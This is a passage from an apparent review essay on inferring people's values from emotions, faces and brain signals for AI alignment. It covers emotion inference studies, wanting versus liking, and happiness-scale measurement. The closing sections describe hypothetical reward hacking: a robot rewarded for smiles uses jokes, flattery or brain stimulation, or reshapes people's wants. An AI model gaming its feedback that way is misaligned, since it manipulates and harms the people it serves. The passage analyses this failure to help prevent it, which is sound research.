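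The model still assumes a planner, and its Boltzmann rule excludes the reversed explanation from the start. That explanation fits Arthur's choices equally well, but it makes the good outcome in the table worth −5 to him, so the model would predict misery where it now predicts joy.

If we could see Arthur's emotion, we could use it to test this assumption. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review of such models, describes what researchers call reverse appraisal, which infers beliefs $b$ and desires $d$ from an emotion $e$ and an outcome $o$:

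$$P(b,d \mid e,o) \propto P(e \mid b,d,o)\,P(b,d)$$

Arthur's joy would then be evidence against the reversed explanation. But this works only if joy still means that he got what he wanted, and Houlihan and colleagues learned what joy means by fitting a model in which players pursue their wants. Using the same model to check whether Arthur pursues his wants would be partly circular.

### Whether observers are right

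Houlihan and colleagues state that they tested how closely the model's predictions matched observers' predictions, not whether either was accurate. The same limit applies to the gambling study, because no real person won or lost on the wheels and the emotions on the sliders came from earlier participants' average ratings. If everyone shared the same mistaken idea of how winning feels, the correlations would be just as high.

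There is a correct answer about what Grace wanted only because the researchers chose it. They blended photographs of facial expressions to match, assuming that she would look pleased if she got what she wanted. The experiment shows that observers can use this rule to infer what she wanted from her expression, but it doesn't show that real people's faces follow the rule.

A model can also agree with observers by reproducing their stereotypes. Houlihan and colleagues invented 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to run for higher office. Observers thought that the engineer cared more about not losing out, so they expected him to feel more envy if the other player stole. The full model partly reproduced such adjustments, scoring 0.44 on the same scale, while the version that ignored the reasons for a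 player's choice scored 0.09. A robot trained on such judgements might use its owner's job to predict envy.

Research that compares predictions with what people report feeling is more informative. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real events in which people rated 25 appraisals, such as whether the event was expected. A computer program used these ratings to pick which of 14 emotions each person had reported, and it was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals therefore carry information about feelings, but the program was still wrong about half the time, even with ratings that a robot watching a face would first have to infer.

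### Whether expressions mean the same thing everywhere

Psychologists disagree about how widely any expression map could apply. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the main positions. Basic emotion theories hold that evolution produced a set of distinct emotions, each suited to a recurring problem such as danger. Panksepp's list of emotional systems, which Sarma and Hay proposed as a prior, belongs to this tradition. Constructivist theories hold that the brain builds each emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts, so the same smile might convey friendliness in one setting and anger in another.

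The main objection to a universal mapping from facial expressions to emotions comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that expressions vary with context and culture. For example, people may scowl when concentrating or be angry without scowling. If so, nobody can reliably tell what someone feels from their face alone.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who reported in 1971 that people in New Guinea with little exposure to the outside world matched photographs of faces to emotional stories much as people elsewhere did. This result is hard to explain if every culture invents its own expressions. It is evidence that people across cultures interpret faces similarly, but it does not show how often people anywhere make those faces when they have those feelings.

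People only partly agree on how to interpret emotions. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes scientific theories of emotion from the everyday theories people use to understand one another. It points out that everyday theories differ across cultures, for instance on what causes shame and what it leads to, and vary with a person's mood and mental health.

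These positions are closer than they sound, because a map need not be universal or perfectly reliable to be useful. Wu and colleagues assume only that people who share a culture and know the situation can infer something about feelings from faces. The greater danger is that a robot trusts its map too much. Suppose a robot again expects smiles at 80% of wanted drinks and 20% of unwanted ones, but a polite guest who dislikes coffee smiles at 60% of the cups. After 100 cups, with 20 more smiles than straight faces, the robot would conclude, with odds of about a trillion to one, that the guest wants coffee. A robot that allowed for politeness would learn less from each smile but would be much less likely to reach that conclusion.

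Yin and colleagues note that social norms and fear of judgement lead people to hide their feelings. Some researchers therefore look for micro-expressions, brief involuntary movements that may appear when someone is hiding an emotion. Most micro-expression datasets contain only a few hundred examples, recorded mainly in laboratories. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity are also hard to fake, but a model trained on one set of brain recordings may not work with other equipment or in other experiments.

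### Learning a task from faces and brain signals

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether a machine could learn what is good and bad in a task from people's spontaneous reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to want it to do well. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so they had no reason to use their expressions to teach the taxi.

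As in the lost keys example, there was little doubt about what people wanted. The researchers knew the reward for each event, so they could train a neural network to predict it from head movements and facial expressions. The network did not see what the taxi was doing, so what it learned could in principle apply to other tasks.

Six of the authors first tried the task themselves. They watched the observers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On a scale where guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, their average was 0.21, which means they put roughly 60% of the pairs in the right order. That average was not significantly better than chance, but one author's score of 0.57 was. The faces therefore contained information about reward, but most of these motivated readers could not extract much of it.

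The trained network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings it had not seen, though they came from the same 17 people. In live sessions with ten new observers, the taxi updated its beliefs about the rewards as it drove, and in nine sessions it earned more than a random policy would. The network also helped to rank a robot's attempts at sorting cans for recycling. After the researchers averaged its scores across observers, its ranking of eight attempts correlated with the true ranking at 0.70. Averaging makes the ranking easier, and a household robot may have only one person's face to learn from.

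Cui and colleagues also identify problems that their experiment avoided. Their observers only had to watch, whereas someone at home might be frowning at an email. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and may come before or after the event it relates to. Someone who knows the robot is watching may change their expression to influence it. This could usefully teach the robot in a CIRL game, but a robot designed to interpret spontaneous reactions would misread the expression.

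Later researchers have not always checked their interpretations with the people they observed. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reviews research on how people react when robots fail, including a study of a robot that presents paintings. In that study, outside annotators labelled each listener's reactions as positive, negative or neutral, and facial expressions and tone of voice were among the best signs of a negative reaction. None of the studies the paper compares with its own asked users for explicit feedback to use as the correct answer. A program trained on annotators' labels learns how other people interpret a listener's reactions, which may differ from what the listener felt.

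Other recent experiments use brain signals, which people cannot easily fake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic response. A program estimated the probability $p$ of this response and gave a simulated robot arm a reward of $1-p$, along with rewards for completing the task and avoiding collisions.

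By the end of training with the brain signals, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task and avoiding collisions, and it succeeded 54% of the time when programmers added detailed rewards for following a good path. The abstract calls the brain-based result comparable to the 54%, which is generous given the 15-percentage-point gap, although results varied widely between runs. The signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes, so no one was reacting to the simulated arm as it learned.

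Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used fNIRS, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. They analysed recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered a robot as it picked up and placed an object. A program used these signals to predict whether each of the robot's actions was good. The predictions sped up learning when the researchers used them to adjust the robot's estimates of each action's value, but had little or no effect when added to its reward. Adding random errors to the signal shrank the benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the brain recordings. But the robot already had a reward function for the task, so the signals only helped it to pursue a known goal.

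*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes extending the use of brain recordings to the training of large AI models. People who rate a model's answers would wear EEG headsets, and signs of reward, value and confidence in their brain activity would supplement their ratings. These signals could show how strongly a rater feels about an answer, but developers would still have to decide what to do when the signals and the rating conflict.

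The experiments with people and machines differ in what they count as a correct answer:

| Study | Evidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | prizes, emotion ratings and drawn faces | other observers' judgements |
| Wu and colleagues | blended photographs | wants and beliefs that the researchers invented |
| Houlihan and colleagues | players' choices and the pot | other observers' predictions |
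| Cui and colleagues | real faces | the rewards that determined observers' pay |
| Kim, Shin and Lee | electrical brain signals | whether the robot had made an error |
| Santaniello and colleagues | blood flow in the brain | whether the action was close to the best one |

Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match what the participants thought of the robot. Someone might have preferred a slower movement farther from the table's edge, and the program would have learned to treat their approval as a sign of an error. Only Cui and colleagues gave the people they observed a personal stake in the outcome, and they did so by choosing what those people would want. Testing whether a robot can read wants that people already have would require some other record of those wants. The obvious record is what people say they want, but relying on it would itself be a normative assumption.

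## Whether feelings track what people value

Researchers let cocaine users choose between two buttons, one of which delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that people can pursue something without enjoying it or consciously desiring it. A robot that went by the users' choices would conclude that they valued the dose, while one that read their feelings perfectly would find no reason to supply it. Even with perfect readings, a robot would still need to know whether a person's feelings show what that person values.

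### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge tested this by watching the faces of rats. Sweet tastes make rats, monkeys, apes and human infants lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. The experimenter puts the taste directly into the animal's mouth, because how much an animal chooses to eat depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that motivation and pleasure can change independently.

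Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Yet they licked their lips as usual when they tasted something sweet, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more pleasure in it. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

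Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward, separately from "liking", the pleasure of having it. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to anything they associate with the drug. The pull grows and can last for years, while the pleasure may stay the same or decline. The pull also depends on the surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight but start to feel it near the end, so a robot that measured craving would get different results in mid-air and on landing.

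A robot would treat people and animals very differently depending on which of the two its prior relied on:

| Case | Wanting | Liking | Robot that goes by wanting | Robot that goes by liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat without dopamine | none | normal | lets it starve | feeds it |
| Apathetic Parkinson's patient | weak | normal | offers no milkshake | offers a milkshake |
| Addicted person who no longer enjoys the drug | strong | weak | supplies the drug | withholds it |
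| Person pressing for a dose too small to feel | present | none | supplies the drug | sees no reason to |

Liking looks like the better guide in all four cases, which supports Sotala's preference for it. But Robinson and Berridge also cite research on people with alcohol use disorder who still enjoy drinking. If one of them sincerely wants to stop, a robot guided by liking would keep serving drinks. The wish to stop is neither a craving nor a pleasure, and ranking it above both is a normative assumption.

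Liking may also be harder than wanting to detect in the brain. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, only a network of small, fragile "hedonic hotspots" can amplify pleasure, whereas the circuits for wanting are larger and more robust. Researchers find these hotspots in rats by altering small patches of brain and watching for changes in lip-licking. That method relies on an expression map that treats lip-licking as a sign of pleasure. Researchers can easily check this map with sweet and bitter tastes, but they have no equally simple check for the pleasure of a career.

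Other theories of addiction amount to rival planner-reward pairs for the same behaviour. A smoker may be responding to a pull towards cigarettes, escaping the distress of withdrawal, or acting out of habit. One early habit theorist didn't notice he was smoking until a visitor pointed it out, while he was recommending apples as a splendid way to avoid it. Robinson and Berridge reply that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that habit cannot explain the ingenious new ways they find to get money and drugs. These are good reasons to think that wanting plays a large part, though Robinson and Berridge accept that distress also drives many people's drug use.

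In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav proposes instead that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. On this view, someone writing a grant application keeps going because they imagine how it would feel to submit it or to miss the deadline. If this is right, a robot that knew which feelings a person expected could explain all their deliberate choices. The cocaine users are a difficult case, since they reported no effect they could have looked forward to. The hypothesis also doesn't show which of the things that motivate people are good for them. Shenhav expects vivid and immediate outcomes to have more influence than distant ones, so the thought of a cigarette now could outweigh the thought of illness in thirty years.

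### The brain's reward function as a target

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) considers whether machines should learn and serve the reward function in a person's brain, which Butlin describes as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. This is narrower than the reward function in a CIRL game, which covers everything that matters to the person. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are positive in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness are negative. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not in the function, because people have to learn to value them.

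Butlin's criterion is that a life that scores highly on the target must be good for the person living it. We can check a target against goods philosophers often list, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, or against the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates a wonderful life. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good, so a target that gave it a high score would be suspect.

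The reward function does fairly well on the first check. If social rewards require real relationships, a life rich in reward would include good company, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It may also include achievement and knowledge, though less obviously, since psychologists have argued that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake. Some researchers propose that this is because the brain treats progress in learning as a reward.

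The second check is harder to pass. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from outside, but a person's brain has to work out from sights and tastes how rewarding something is and then generate its own signal. If the "agent" is the part of the brain that receives this signal, electrical stimulation could give it a highly rewarding life. The Experience Machine would also be highly rewarding if pleasure and reward were the same thing. Berridge's experiments count against that because they show that dopamine does not produce pleasure, and many models treat dopamine neurons as the brain's channel for reward.

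Butlin's most basic doubt is whether people have a single reward function at all, because the brain may use several learning systems that reward different things. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, raise a related doubt. A hamburger has no fixed value, because it is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less again to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that people try to get closer to target levels of many things at once. If $\theta^*$ is the list of target levels and $\theta$ the person's current state, an action that leads to state $\theta'$ is worth

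$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

Someone short of 4 units of water and 3 of food is at a distance of 5 from the target. A unit of water is worth 0.76 to them and a unit of food 0.53. After they have had three units of water, a fourth is worth 0.16, while a unit of food is worth 0.93.

A reward function can represent all this if the state includes the person's needs and targets. However, Juechems and Summerfield think that people also acquire targets as they learn, for things such as financial stability and moral worth, which an innate reward function would not contain. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward shapes what an artificial agent becomes and does not measure how good outcomes are. If the same holds for people, their reward functions would help explain how they came to love books, but not how much they love them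 now. The brain's reward function would then be more useful as a prior about where values come from than as a target.

### Choosing against expected happiness

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) directly compared people's choices with the happiness they expected. In one of its 13 scenarios, people compared a job that paid \$80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep with one that paid \$140,000 and allowed six. They said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. The 2,699 respondents included patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults.

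On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time, but the figure varied a great deal between scenarios:

| Options (respondents) | Chose the happier option | Expected the first to be happier, chose the second | Expected the second to be happier, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Sleep or income (patients) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
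| Legacy or income (patients) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Concert or duty (patients) | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Concert or birthday (students) | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Education or social life (students) | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Interesting or practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The students' figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. Most of the mismatches lean one way. If they were careless answers, they should have been about as common in both directions, as they were for the apple and the orange. In every scenario that involved money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

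Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what people chose. Of the other predictions Benjamin and colleagues asked for, the most useful were about sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. This suggests that some students prefer a practical career because they value things besides their own happiness. Earlier researchers had proposed that people mistakenly give too much weight to things they can measure, such as pay. A robot that accepted this earlier explanation would place the mismatch in the students' planner and steer them towards the interesting career. If it instead concluded that they value other things, it would place the mismatch in their reward function and help them into the practical career.

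The scenarios were hypothetical, and people's answers to such questions may depend on their own circumstances. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones.

### Predicting one's own feelings

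People may also be wrong about what will make them happy. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate how strongly events such as a break-up or an election will affect them. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of this error comes from how researchers ask. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has lost and to predict how happy they will feel in general. After the election, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the result. Most people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the result, so they predict their feelings about the result but later report their general happiness.

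Levine and colleagues asked 394 students with a favourite in the 2008 American presidential election about their happiness, either in general or about the result. Across their experiments, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about an event. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without a reminder of the event, and a clearer question reduced this error. Two critics rejected this analysis and defended the original finding of overestimation. A 2024 review, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, calls the evidence for such errors mixed.

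People seem to predict how intensely they will feel something better than how often or for how long. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) followed 178 medical students through the process that assigns them to hospitals for further training. The students predicted the intensity of their happiness about the result more accurately than its frequency or duration, and said they had relied most on intensity when ranking hospitals. Carlson and colleagues see this as a sign that people use their better predictions. But they also cite research showing that satisfaction with life depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely. A robot that asks "How happy would this hospital make you?" may therefore learn how the student will feel on the day the result arrives, but little about how the student will feel in the years that follow.

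### What ranked answers can reveal

A robot could wait and ask people how happy they are, but it would still have to interpret their answers. Suppose it serves someone coffee on 100 evenings and tea on another 100, and each time asks whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. With coffee they always answer "pretty happy". With tea they answer "very happy" 55 times and "not too happy" 45 times. If the robot scores the answers 0, 1 and 2, coffee averages 1 and tea 1.1. But the robot only knows the order of the answers, not how far apart they are. If "pretty happy" should score 1.15 instead of 1, coffee has the higher average.

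In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang show that the problem goes deeper. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and how people are distributed within that range also matters. In one of their examples, group B seems happier than group A however one scores the answers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
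| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Average, if happiness follows a bell curve | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average on the stretched scale | −0.75 | −0.77 |

The bell-curve averages place the boundary between the lower two answers at 0 and the boundary between the upper two at 1. The last row replaces each level of happiness $h$ with $-e^{-2h}$, which keeps everyone in the same order and so fits the same answers. A fall in $h$ from 0 to −1 then matters about seven times as much as a fall from 1 to 0. Happiness varies more in group B, so B has more people at the bottom, and on the new scale their misery outweighs the advantage of the rest.

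Bond and Lang prove that if two groups' distributions have the same general shape but differ at all in spread, some order-preserving change of scale reverses the ranking of their averages. Without assumptions about the distribution, the data can settle the ranking only in extreme cases. With two possible answers, for example, everyone in one group would have to say "happy" and everyone in the other "unhappy". One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. Whether it appears to have raised average happiness depends on the assumed distribution, although there is strong evidence that it reduced symptoms of depression.

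Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reply that a reversal matters only if people might really use the scale in the way it requires. They measure how unequal the gaps between neighbouring answers are:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest standard deviation possible}}$$

$C$ is 0 when all the gaps on a scale are equal and 1 when only one gap counts. The revised scores for the coffee drinker have a $C$ of 0.15. In their experiments, the researchers found that many people used scales linearly or nearly so, and they treat values of $C$ below 0.2 as plausible.

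Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. About 25% of the wellbeing results from leading economics journals could change sign under a plausible scale, and 60% could under any scale that preserved the order of the answers. The estimates that could change sign were mostly imprecise. In the 2025 version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, plausible scales reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates. They also found that discrete and continuous questions about life satisfaction gave nearly identical results, which suggests that variation within each answer is a minor problem in practice.

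Response times are a different remedy. In a survey of about 4,000 people, Liu and Netzer could not rank any two groups by overall happiness from the answers alone. With response times, they could rank most pairs, but only when the question had two possible answers. The speed of a middle answer does not show how happy someone is, because moving away from one boundary brings them closer to the other.

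These replies make it reasonable to trust happiness surveys about the direction of a large, well-measured effect, but they give less support to the surveys' estimates of how large effects are. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the importance of unemployment relative to income varied substantially even under plausible scales. A robot would need that comparison to help someone choose between a secure job and a better-paid one.

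### Promises and outcomes nobody feels

A woman might promise her dying brother that she will look after his dog, even though she dislikes it. She might sigh when it needs a walk and smile when a neighbour takes it for the weekend. A robot that judged what she wants from these reactions would find the dog another home, although she is determined to keep her word.

The robot might do better if it also noticed her guilt at the thought of giving the dog away. Shenhav's hypothesis implies that expected feelings of this kind make her keep the promise. But even if guilt motivates her, it may not be what she cares about. A pill that removed the guilt would make her feel as good as keeping the promise does, but she would probably refuse it, because she cares about what happens to the dog.

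Her feelings can respond only to what she believes. Let $o$ be what happens to the dog and $\hat{o}$ what she thinks happens to it. She cares about $o$, but her smiles and sighs depend on $\hat{o}$. If the dog is ill-treated in a new home and she never finds out, her feelings won't reflect it. They also can't reflect how her executors spend the money she leaves in her will for the dog's care, because she will be dead.

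Feelings can still be evidence about such values, because people have feelings about the future while they are alive. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, some patients expected to be happier with a career that would bring influence and fame after their death, but chose the easier one. More patients chose a concert while expecting a duty to make them happier than chose the duty while expecting the concert to make them happier. In those two scenarios, expected happiness favoured legacy and duty more than choice did. The students' answers about the birthday showed the opposite pattern, so neither measure is always the better guide to what people feel they ought to do.

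### Rewarding a machine for smiles

A machine rewarded for signs of good feeling has an incentive to produce those signs by any available means. *Reward Function Design* calls this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a reward function gives points for behaviour contrary to what the programmer wanted. One of its examples is a boat in the video game Coast Runners that scores highly in an undesired way.

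The coffee drinker, who would be better off with tea in the evening, can show how this might happen with smiles. As before, they smile at 80% of evening teas and 20% of evening coffees. Now the robot discovers that a joke makes them smile 95% of the time, whatever is in the cup:

| Robot's action | Reward to the person | Chance of a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | ½ | 80% |
| Coffee | 0 | 20% |
| Tea and a joke | ½ | 95% |
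| Coffee and a joke | 0 | 95% |

If the robot is rewarded for smiles, it no longer has any reason to prefer tea, and it will serve coffee if coffee is quicker to make. The person's smile was a good sign of which drink suited them only while the smile depended mainly on the drink.

A robot in a CIRL game is in a better position because its reward is the person's reward, and smiles are only evidence of it. If the robot knows that jokes produce smiles with either drink, then by Bayes' theorem a smile that follows a joke gives it no information about the drink. It also gains nothing by misleading itself, since more confidence about the coffee would not make the coffee any better for the person.

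This protection fails if the robot's expression map leaves out jokes. The robot would then make the same mistake as one that takes a guest's polite smiles at face value, and become almost certain that the person wants coffee.

Other measures of feeling can have the same problem. A machine rewarded for high scores on a happiness questionnaire could lower a person's standards until they rated an ordinary day "very happy". One rewarded for signs of pleasure in the brain would have a reason to stimulate the brain directly. One rewarded for how often people return to it could make them want it more without making them like it more. At the extreme, a machine might replace a person's wants with others easier to satisfy, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of overriding.

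Designers can include jokes, flattery and comforting lies in the expression map, so that the robot discounts the smiles these produce. But a capable robot will find ways of pleasing people that its designers did not anticipate, and it will treat the resulting smiles as evidence that it has served those people well.
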